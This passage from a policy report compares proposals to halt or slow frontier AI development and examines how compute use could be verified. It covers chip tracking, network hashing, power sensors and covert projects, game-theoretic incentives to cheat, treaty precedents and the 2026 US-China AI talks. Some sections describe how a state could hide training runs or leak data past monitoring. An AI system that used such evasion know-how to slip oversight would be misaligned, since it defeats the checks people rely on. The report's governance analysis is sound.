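The accord could still help with pacing. Amodei sees it as support for steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and companies used to outside scrutiny might accept a binding limit more easily. The signatories also left open the possibility that Congress would turn the accord into law. The controls and audits would then bind American companies, but Congress would have to add any limit on training or research.

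### The proposals side by side

| | MIRI draft | Plan A | Pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and research towards more capable general AI | Models above a shared ceiling, secret AI research and AI chips outside licensed data centres | Using new models for research too soon (Amodei) or spending too much compute on capabilities (Larsen and Dean) |
| What continues | Use of existing models, specialised AI and small training runs | Training and sale of better models below the ceiling, and published research | Most training, research and sales, at a slower pace |
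| Who decides | A council led by the United States and China | The United States and China jointly, with other countries having little say | Companies and evaluators at first, then governments |
| How long it lasts | Until superintelligence is safe to build, perhaps decades | From 2029 to about 2040 | No fixed period; IFP's version starts only if a threshold is crossed |

The proposals also differ in what happens if they fail. A country that left the MIRI agreement would still have its chips, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it might be able to build superintelligence quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could extend the time needed to a decade or more, but they rejected that option to preserve the benefits of existing AI. Under Plan A, a defector would start with more chips, better algorithms and AI systems as good as top human experts. Pacing leaves the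 least unused capacity for a defector to exploit because companies keep developing AI throughout, but for the same reason it gains the least time.

### Whether to restrict research

The strongest disagreement is about whether to restrict research. Scher and colleagues dislike doing so but see no alternative for a long halt. They worry about steady progress, sudden jumps, and entirely different ways of building AI that might need far less compute than current methods. A limit on training size would not stop such methods.

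In the discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement, a critic of Plan A goes further and wants to restrict what researchers may publish or teach about advanced AI. Google published the transformer in a research paper, and its competitors built their businesses on it. The critic argues that the field would move more slowly if each company had to discover such things for itself. Under this proposal, researchers would need security clearances, and Chinese officials would work inside American laboratories and American officials inside Chinese ones. Governments have long imposed similar secrecy on research into nuclear weapons and military radar.

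Kokotajlo replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI and companies' claims that their systems are safe. This would hurt safety research, because outsiders often find faults that a developer has missed or doesn't want to report. Another commenter pointed out that if both governments secretly knew how to build superintelligence cheaply, each could do so without the other noticing. The critic answered that secrecy would at least delay the discovery of such a method. But it would not keep the agreement stable afterwards.

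Others doubt that the danger from low-compute breakthroughs justifies such measures. A commenter on Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that big improvements that work with far less compute than frontier models use have been rare, and that Plan A gives no particular reason to expect more of them. This argument is reasonable over a few years, but over several decades even a rare breakthrough becomes fairly likely, and one could be enough to defeat the agreement.

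It is also hard to define which research an agreement should forbid, because safety research can also increase capabilities. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, partly to make AI follow human intentions. The method also made chatbots much more useful. Work on understanding a model's internal processes could show developers how to improve it. A ban on everything that might increase capabilities would forbid much safety research, while an exemption for anything described as safety research would be easy to abuse.

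Scher and colleagues deal with part of this problem by listing approved training methods, so that inspectors do not have to decide whether a new one is dangerous. They expect little harm to other sciences, but concede that the restrictions may have to be fairly broad within AI, which includes most alignment research. Under such a list, researchers could study existing models, but they would need permission to try a new way of training a safer one.

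Scher and colleagues think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research. They accept that governments would have to track these people and that an authoritarian government could abuse this power. But they argue that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be a far greater concentration of power.

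*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes measuring the compute used for each kind of research and capping the amount used for capabilities research, rather than banning it. Auditors would still have to distinguish capabilities research from other work, which is the subject of a supplement to the paper. But a wrong decision does less harm under a cap. If an auditor counts a safety experiment as capabilities research, the company loses a little of its allowance, whereas under a ban the researcher would have to stop.

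For a pause of two or three years, a cap of this kind and a low limit on training are probably enough, and governments could leave researchers free to study and publish what they like. In a halt of several decades, the original limits would stay useful for even 25 years only if the yearly gain from algorithms fell from threefold to about 1.2-fold. Having less compute would slow algorithmic progress, but probably not by that much. Governments that want a halt on MIRI's timescale will therefore probably have to restrict some research, and they should expect to lose some safety research too.

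## Checking that the parties comply

The United States and China would not trust each other to keep an agreement, so each would need its own evidence that the other was complying. Verification means the methods of getting that evidence, and most start with chips. Inspectors have to find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, confirm that owners gather them in declared data centres, and check what the chips there are doing. They also have to look for covert projects, meaning AI development that one party hides from the others.

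In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals and found that they focus more on supervising known chips than on finding hidden ones. Yet Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as AI takes less compute to build.

### Finding the chips that already exist

The draft by Scher and colleagues gives each party 120 days to find its larger chip clusters and register the chips' location, type and quantity, with serial numbers where possible. Governments could order owners to report their chips, then check the reports against sales records and question the technicians who build data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2025) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras, if the host country let them in.

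According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has used public records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Further work could probably trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Finding where the chips are is harder. Epoch AI has identified the data centres for only 15% of them, though it looked only for large data centres.

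Smuggled chips are especially hard to trace because the sales record ends with an intermediary. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and press investigations that smugglers had diverted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, less than half of its central estimate of the total diverted.

Satellites can find large data centres without the owner's help. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images and missed every smaller one. This was only one test, and intelligence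 agencies may do better.

*Introducing Plan A* expects a combination of such methods to track down 98.5% of existing chips. That figure is plausible because most chips are in huge data centres, but the remaining 1.5% could still be a very large number of chips.

### Following new chips from the factory

New chips are easier to track because few companies make advanced processors and high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors would record each AI chip at the factory and follow it through testing, packaging and assembly to a declared data centre. They could recognise AI chips by their large memory and specialised circuits, and exclude phone chips.

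Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction. If inspectors could not track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop making AI chips.

Governments could do all this with existing methods, although they would have to set up the system. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles is a precedent. It let American and Soviet inspectors monitor the gates of former missile factories for 13 years. The inspectors could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, vehicles big enough to carry a missile.

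Thieves might still steal chips in transit, and even a small theft is enough for a small cluster. Secret factories are a less immediate concern, because Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could hide one capable of making frontier AI chips today. China's own chip industry matters more for now, because American inspectors would need access to factories in China to count the chips it makes.

### Declared data centres and the 16-chip limit

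The next step is to gather the chips where inspectors can watch them. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The draft by Scher and colleagues exempts clusters with no more computing power than 16 H100 chips.

Whether 16 is a sensible limit depends on how long an unmonitored cluster would take to train a forbidden model. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If n chips run at a fraction u of full speed, a training run of C FLOP takes

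C / (n × 10¹⁵ × u) seconds.

With 16 chips at 50% of full speed, a run of 10²² FLOP takes about two weeks and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP about four years. The longer times in the previous section assumed 40%. Chips can process 8-bit numbers twice as fast, and the draft counts every operation, so lower precision halves both times, to about one week and two years.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP, 16-bit | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP, 8-bit | How easily outsiders could find it |
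|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 2 years | Legal without monitoring |
| 100 | 7.6 months | 3.8 months | No distinctive outward sign |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 12 days | Looks like an ordinary commercial building |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 1.2 days | Usually visible to satellites unless the owner conceals it |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 2.8 hours | Hard to conceal |

The 16-chip limit therefore protects the ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP fairly well. It does not enforce the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP, above which a run needs approval, because an owner who stays within the limit could pass that threshold within two weeks. Scher and colleagues accept this because models of that size have so far seemed harmless.

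The limit is weakest against further training of existing models. The draft forbids such training above 10²³ FLOP, but sixteen chips could reach that in ten weeks to five months. Someone who had downloaded a strong open-weight model could therefore improve it illegally on an unmonitored cluster.

Raising the limit to 1,000 chips would spare many owners from inspection, but any of them could then train a forbidden model in about three weeks. Lowering it to eight, which Scher and colleagues consider possible, would double the training times for a legal cluster but subject more small owners to inspection.

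Owners might also link several small clusters. Sixty-three clusters of 16 chips have slightly more computing power than 1,000 H100s. The draft therefore treats chips as one cluster if they work together, share a site or exchange data at more than 25 gigabits a second. It also restricts research on training methods that would work across scattered sites.

The table also shows a gap in enforcement. Clusters of 100 to 1,000 H100s are illegal and could train a forbidden model within months or weeks, but satellites would probably miss them. Only sales records, police work and informants are likely to find them, and all three depend heavily on the government of the country where the chips are.

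### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors also have to know what the chips in a declared data centre are computing. The same chips can answer customers' questions, which all the proposals allow, or train a forbidden model. Training usually requires chips to exchange much more data than answering questions does, so inspectors could block training by limiting the connections between chips.

A limit of 10 megabytes a second on the data each rack of chips sends would leave plenty of capacity for text. But sharing one update to a model with a trillion parameters (its adjustable numbers), at one byte each, would take more than a day, and ordinary training may need an update every few seconds. The limit would become a less reliable check if developers learned to train frontier models with little communication.

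In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe three technical ways to monitor chips: devices that record network traffic, sensors that measure power use, and security features inside the chips. They think each could verify compliance on its own if fully developed, and that using several would guard against the failure of one. But they expect a determined state could get around all three until researchers make substantial progress.

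*Network recording.* *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records all traffic entering or leaving a data centre as hashes. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the data. Inspectors could later ask the operator to show that its declared work matches the recorded hashes. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* stresses that the gateway must capture nearly everything, because an operator could use any channel the gateway missed to send out a forbidden model's results.

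Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results. Tiny differences between runs have made this difficult, since a cheat could blame a mismatch on random noise or hide a message in it. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that a verifier who knows the relevant settings can reproduce a model's output exactly, so a cheat could no longer blame a mismatch on noise. The paper demonstrates exact reproduction on several generations of Nvidia chips.

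The sample can be small. If inspectors recheck a random fraction p of all outputs and the operator has falsified k of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Rechecking one output in a thousand would give a 95% chance of catching an operator that had falsified 3,000 of them. But this works only if inspectors also know that the operator has declared all its work.

*Power sensors* could help inspectors detect undeclared work. If declared jobs account for only 60% of the computing that a data centre's power use implies, inspectors would ask about the other 40%. The operator might disguise forbidden training as inefficient permitted work, so inspectors need to know how much power each kind of work should use. Researchers are starting to collect this data. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites a dataset of the current that Nvidia H200 chips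 draw, including when training is hidden among customers' requests.

*Features inside chips.* Some chips can already run a program in a protected area that even the chip's owner cannot read, and certify which program ran. In principle, a chip could use this to prove that a training run stayed below a limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that this needs more research because current versions do not work across the hundreds or thousands of chips used in frontier training runs. The inspecting country must also trust that the manufacturer has not built in a way to cheat.

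Estimates of the time needed to develop monitoring technology vary with the method and the level of security. Plan A estimates one to two years for its technology. Scher and colleagues expect chip features that could withstand a competent state to take two to five years to develop, plus time to install. Plan A's estimate is therefore plausible for equipment that inspectors attach to existing data centres, but too optimistic for secure new chips.

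Governments could begin an agreement before the verification technology is ready by switching off any chips whose use they cannot verify. Inspectors can confirm that a data centre has no power much more easily than they can tell what it is computing. But the owners and users would lose the data centre's services in the meantime.

Even perfect monitoring of training would not show whether existing models were doing AI research, because a model doing that research uses chips much as it would when writing software for a customer. Scher and colleagues say it is much harder to check that a model is not doing dangerous work than to check that nobody is training a new one. To enforce proposed limits on how much compute companies use for research, inspectors would therefore need to examine what the models are working on, as well as the chips.

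### Looking for covert projects

A state that meant to cheat would keep some chips out of the declared data centres. In the *AI 2040* scenario where China tries this, it hides about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has about 200 million. That would be 1.5% of a national stock of about 33 million. In theory, the hidden chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in just over an hour.

Plan A can tolerate a covert project of this size because the licensed projects have hundreds of times more chips and keep advancing. Plan A estimates that the covert project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Under a halt, the licensed projects would stop advancing while the covert one caught up and overtook them. A halt therefore needs much better detection than Plan A does, and finding 98.5% of chips would not make it safe.

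The decade also depends on inspectors keeping control of the large declared sites. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that a project with enough accumulated compute and software could secretly reach superintelligence within a week. If so, inspectors would need to notice misuse of a declared data centre within hours or days.

Electricity use can reveal large hidden sites. Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, which would stand out on most grids. But some naval reactors generate more than that, so a state might power a covert project off the grid. Smaller sites are easier to overlook, because a cluster of 100 H100s draws about 100 kilowatts, and millions of ordinary businesses each use as much. Access to a utility's records also requires its cooperation, which a cheating government could refuse.

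Spies, interviews and whistleblowers can reveal a project that leaves no visible signs. These methods exist today, and Scher and Thiergart think states could use them within a year. They are more likely to work when more people know the secret. If each of 500 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it is more than 99%, compared with 18% for 20 people. But a government can choose loyal staff and threaten them, so their decisions are not independent and the true chances are probably lower.

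Scher and colleagues suggest offering informants money and asylum. Inspectors would also interview researchers and keep track of where they work, which could reveal a large team that had disappeared from public life. But a few researchers working on a new approach with ordinary computers might escape notice.

Plan A puts a covert project's chance of success below 10% and concludes that it would not be worth trying. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objects that China might join and cheat anyway, because slowing America would be a gain in itself. This explains why China might join, but it would get that gain without cheating. A covert project would put the gain at risk, because the agreement could end if the project were discovered. That risk deters cheating only if the other parties would respond to a violation.

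### Embedded evaluators

Amodei wants companies to give embedded outside evaluators the same access as employees. These evaluators could read internal test results, talk to staff and notice when a model began doing research without human review. Chip records cannot show what researchers are planning or how much of the work they leave to AI.

Scher and colleagues propose a more intrusive version, in which the United States and China would place auditors in selected organisations, including former AI developers and projects whose permitted work resembles forbidden research. On-site inspection has domestic precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses cannot operate without government inspectors present. A company or its government would find it much harder to accept officials from a rival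 power.

Companies could start using embedded evaluators now, since the arrangement needs no new technology. METR's recent work at OpenAI and Anthropic is a partial example, but it also shows the limits of such access, because the visit to OpenAI was short and Anthropic made redactions. An evaluator who is allowed to see everything but publish little can warn the company, but cannot do much to reassure a competitor or another country. An evaluator in one office also might not learn about a secret project in another.

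### A consortium to build the tools

Governments could develop the missing verification technology before they agree on what to limit. In August 2026, IFP proposed that CAISI and industry jointly lead an AI Verification Consortium to prototype and deploy it. The consortium would set up shared test hardware for companies, government and nonprofits, and launch prize competitions funded by philanthropists. Two federal research funders, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the National Science Foundation, would run their own research programmes.

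The consortium would also coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre, where engineers could test network recording, power sensors and secure chips together at a realistic scale. They could measure how much the equipment slows computation and invite attackers to try to hide a training run. Baker and colleagues likewise recommend pilot programmes and adversarial testing, because many of the devices they describe do not yet exist or have never been tested against a determined cheat.

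An American data centre alone would not persuade China, which would suspect that American devices were being used to spy. IFP therefore also wants the United States to prepare verification measures with China through the two countries' dialogue on AI, and to work on them with other countries' AI institutes. It recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor foreign compute without the other country's help.

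Developing these tools is one of the cheaper ways to prepare for an agreement, and they would be useful for domestic rules too. It is also urgent if AI could replace companies' human researchers in 2027, as recent forecasts suggest. If governments wait for a treaty before they start, the one to five years of development would be added to the years spent negotiating.

### Inspection and secrets

Closer inspection makes cheating harder but exposes more information. Developers want to protect their model weights, training methods and customers' data, and governments also have military secrets to protect. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would examine all the training code and data before approving a training run above 10²² FLOP, and they could ask for copies of the model. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing. To limit leaks, the draft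 requires access to be logged and forbids inspectors to take storage devices or data away.

Such safeguards protect a model better than they protect a training method. Suppose a computer used to recheck a company's work could secretly leak 1,000 bits a second. Leaking a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would take about 250 years, while leaking a 100-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 13 minutes. Plan A partly avoids this problem by requiring companies to publish their methods. For other agreements, it is safer to check hashes and rerun work on computers that the developer controls, but inspectors then need a way to confirm that those computers report results accurately.

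Military data centres are harder to check. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and fewer visits by foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Governments would probably insist on an exception like this, but it creates an obvious place for a covert project. Inspectors could at least count the chips going in and out, and measure the site's power use and network traffic from outside. They would learn less about what the chips were doing, so a strict agreement might have to cap the number of chips at such sites.

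Governments could also abuse verification. A mechanism that lets an international body switch off chips remotely could be used to shut down a country's hospitals or businesses in an unrelated dispute. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any such action. They also confine their study to projects that use thousands of chips for months, so inspectors can leave smaller users alone.

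The optimistic conclusions of Baker and colleagues support rules for frontier companies and large data centres, but they do not show that governments could enforce a limit of 16 chips. To enforce that limit, governments would need to inspect universities and small companies and investigate private chip sales. A country willing to do so could probably find most small clusters on its own territory, but would have great difficulty proving to a rival that it had found them all.

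## Getting states to sign and keeping them in

Governments sign an agreement if they expect to do better inside it than outside, and they keep it if they expect to lose more by cheating than they would gain. For AI, both judgements depend on how dangerous each government thinks the race is and how much it could gain from a secret lead.

### When a government would cheat

Suppose the United States and China have both promised to slow down, and each must decide in secret whether to keep its promise. The table shows one country's score for each outcome, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), in two games from game theory.

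| Outcome for one government | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| It races while the other holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back while the other races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing scores higher whatever the other side does, so a promise alone gives neither side a reason to hold back. In the assurance game, a government does best by doing what the other does. If it thinks the other will hold back with probability p, its expected score is 4p + (1 − p) for holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p) for racing, so it holds back if p is above one half. Inspections can help in the assurance game just by reassuring each government that the other is holding back, but to help in the prisoner's dilemma they must also lead to punishment for racing.

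Which game a government is in depends largely on how likely it thinks it is to lose control of the AI it builds. Suppose it values controlling the first superintelligence at 100, losing control of it at −400 and a joint slowdown at 50. If the chance of losing control is r, racing alone is worth 100(1 − r) − 400r, or 100 − 500r. That is more than the slowdown is worth only if r is below 10%. Experts disagree about whether the real risk is that high. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) cites a senior Anthropic safety researcher who sees a 10% chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade, and analysts who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

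The two governments may also have different incentives because they judge the risk differently. If Washington puts the risk at 2% and Beijing at 20%, Beijing would be willing to hold back, but only if it trusted Washington to do the same. Washington would cheat, and Beijing can work this out, so it races too. A deal based on trust can therefore fail if just one government is unworried, which makes shared evidence of danger valuable. The Center for American Progress suggested that American officials open the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face incident and take questions from the Chinese side. It also argues that the Chinese Communist Party has a selfish reason to care, because an AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule, and the party probably thinks such an AI is most likely to come from an American company in a hurry.

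On 8 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His remark could describe an assurance game, in which the United States might pause if China did, or a prisoner's dilemma, in which the United States would race either way and China's behaviour would only be an excuse. The Center for American Progress acknowledges that both readings are possible.

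### How likely detection has to be

In a prisoner's dilemma, a government complies only if

chance of being caught × penalty > chance of escaping × gain.

With a gain of 100 and a penalty of 50, the chance of being caught must exceed two in three. In general it must exceed gain ÷ (gain + penalty):

| Gain from cheating | Penalty if caught | Chance of being caught must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 67% |
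| 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 100 | 400 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 71% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 95% |

The condition assumes that a cheat who is caught loses the gain. A government that is caught only after it has built a decisively powerful AI keeps the gain and may be able to ignore the penalty, so only detection before that point counts. The other parties must also be willing to punish a breach. If inspectors would catch a breach 80% of the time but the others would punish it only 75% of the time, the chance of punishment is 60%, too low for the first row of the table. Governments often hesitate to punish a major trading partner on evidence they cannot publish.

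Plan A estimates that a covert project would have less than a 10% chance of success. If so, cheating would be worthwhile on average only if the gain from success were more than nine times the penalty for failure. That would deter a government that hoped for a commercial advantage, but perhaps not one that expected to dominate the world.

Countries often keep agreements even without a formal penalty because they will deal with each other again. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a government that cheats gains one point once, then loses one point in every later round because the other side races too. It therefore loses overall if there is more than one further round, so a government that expects this has reason not to cheat. The prospect of future dealings works well for trade agreements and fairly well for missile agreements, but it works badly for AI if a single successful breach could end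 the competition for good.

### A model of the race without a deal

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled AI teams that race without an agreement. Each team has a given capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them.

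If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader settles on

safety = lead ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1.

To see why, suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and winning would be worth about s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It prefers to lose as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader can choose any safety level up to Δ/e without giving the runner-up a reason to cut its own safety to win.

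With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), the chance of disaster is 70%. Either doubling the lead or halving the enmity cuts it to 40%. Export controls are meant to increase the lead, while an agreement could reduce enmity by guaranteeing the loser a share of the benefits.

More teams make the race more dangerous because the top two are usually closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly at random over a range, the average gap between the top two is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. Armstrong and his co-authors found that information about the teams' capabilities also increases the danger, because teams that do not know who is ahead have less idea how much safety they must give up to win. This is a reason for caution about unlimited transparency, since each side could use what it learns to judge how much safety to give up.

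The model assumes that the first team to finish wins everything, that each team chooses its safety level only once, and that nobody can negotiate or punish. It also assumes that teams can make their systems safe by slowing down by a known amount. Researchers do not yet know how to align very capable systems at any speed, so a real leader could give up its whole lead and still fail. The model's leader also uses its entire lead for precautions because it gains nothing from winning by a wider margin. A real company earns money from a wider margin, so it will probably be less careful.

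### Precedents

States have often limited dangerous technologies, with mixed results:

| Agreement | Time to negotiate | Verification | Outcome | How AI differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Deadlock within months; talks stopped in 1948 | An international authority would have owned and inspected dangerous nuclear work | No agreement; the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 | Private companies lead, and the rival is only months behind |
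| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | About 3 years from the first full drafts | International inspectors account for nuclear material | Nearly every state joined; nine now have nuclear weapons | Nobody can copy uranium, but anyone with a model's weights can copy them |
| SALT I, 1972 | 2½ years | Satellites, without inspections | Both sides froze missile launchers but added warheads | Satellites can count missile silos but cannot see what a chip is computing |
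| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | About 3 years | None | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme | Frontier training needs many scarce chips, while a weapons laboratory can be small |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | 6 years, with a break | Inspections on site | The parties destroyed 2,692 missiles; the treaty ended in 2019 | A missile has one use, while a chip can also run a hospital's software |
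| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 9 months, after a 1985 framework | National reports and measurements of the atmosphere | Countries phased out about 99% of the listed chemicals | Industry had substitutes for the chemicals, and AI training leaves no trace in the air |

The Baruch Plan failed largely over the order of steps. The United States offered to give up its atomic bombs once an international authority controlled the technology everywhere. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before inspections began, and it also refused to give up its veto over punishments. Either order left one side exposed for years. An AI agreement would have the same problem if China had to reveal its chips before the United States slowed down, or if the United States had to slow down first. The parties could reduce the problem by moving in small steps, such as each registering a tenth of its data centres at a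 time, so that neither risks much at any step.

States would also have to divide up whatever AI compute they allow. The United States has roughly seven to nine times as much as China, so a freeze at current levels would preserve its advantage, while equal limits would remove it. SALT I is encouraging because the superpowers accepted unequal numbers. It allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 land-based missiles and the United States 1,054, partly because the United States was ahead in bombers and in fitting several warheads to one missile. But SALT I limited launchers, not warheads, so both countries kept adding warheads. Better algorithms could similarly undermine a limit on chips.

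Some governments joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because it offered help with civilian nuclear power and a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Far fewer have them today, partly because of the treaty and partly because of American security guarantees. The treaty mostly restrained countries that did not yet have the weapons, whereas an AI agreement would have to restrain the countries leading in AI. Smaller countries might still accept a similar bargain, agreeing not to build frontier models in return for access to AI services.

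The Biological Weapons Convention is the clearest warning that insiders may not expose a secret programme for years. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet Western governments had mainly suspicions about it until a senior scientist defected in 1989, about 14 years after the convention took effect. The programme stayed secret because the state chose, watched and isolated its staff. Relying on whistleblowers to find covert AI projects in a closed society would therefore be very risky.

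The Montreal Protocol shows the value of reliable detection. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell. The scientists did not need permission to inspect factories because they could detect the gas in the atmosphere. The protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. Members of an AI agreement could similarly withhold chips from non-members.

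Negotiating an agreement could take too long. Apart from the Montreal Protocol, the successful negotiations took between two and a half and six years. In the earlier worked example, the leading country is 24 months from a dangerous level of AI, so talks as long as those on SALT I would end six months too late. A US treaty also needs the support of two thirds of the Senate. A president can conclude a less formal agreement faster, but the next president can easily drop it.

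States can leave a treaty much faster than they can join one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, and the INF Treaty required six. Six months was short compared with the time needed to design and deploy a new missile, but it is about as long as the American lead in AI, and a government could spend the notice period preparing to race. An AI agreement would need inspections and limits that last through the notice period, and perhaps beyond it.

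### Where US–Chinese talks stand

The United States and China are talking about AI but have not agreed to limit its development. President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November.

Before the September summit, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV published a post that observers took as China's conditions for talks. According to the Center for American Progress, CCTV asked the two sides to distinguish real security threats from technological competition, and asked the United States to show that any rules would bind its own companies. China thus had reason to suspect that American safety proposals were disguised export controls. Officials from the two countries then held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 24 September 2026).

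At the summit, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, officially called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to trigger a warning or what each side would have to report. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the reporter that such working-level contacts could make the relationship more durable.

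The Center for American Progress had hoped for five results from the dialogue. One was the incident channel, and the dialogue partly achieved another, a regular working group. The Center wanted the working group to discuss pacing, but the published terms do not mention pacing. The governments also did not define what counts as a genuine security threat or commit to publishing alignment research.

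The governments planned another round of the dialogue for November. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, an account linked to CCTV, expected it to cover a common scale of risks and rules for reporting incidents, including deadlines and consequences for failing to report. Such rules would be a step towards a binding agreement, though one about information. Bessent's hopes were more modest. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow development.

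It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as due, and reported that the governments had not said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. A week later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) also gave November as the date of the next round. In it, Gilad Abiri proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

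Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how this would work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on minimum guardrails, but the military commitment was the only specific one Bessent described.

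None of these commitments limits AI development, so none gains time for safety research. The military understanding covers how armed forces use AI, and the incident channel is used only after something has gone wrong. They could make a later agreement easier, because officials who have exchanged warnings about real incidents would know more about each other's systems and honesty.

Trump and Xi do not seem close to going further. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and ABC News quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Xi said at the summit that AI must always remain under human control, but this does not commit China to any specific action. In Shenzhen the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for what Xi calls strategic stability, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts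 to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). But Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls. They expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### What happens if an agreement collapses

The AI Futures Project has tested deals like Plan A in war games, in which participants play governments, companies and AI systems, and the deals often broke down. The games can't show how likely a real deal is to fail, because the players faced lower stakes than real ministers would and the organisers chose the starting conditions. But the results are some evidence that such deals are fragile, since the group favours them and had no obvious reason to make them look that way.

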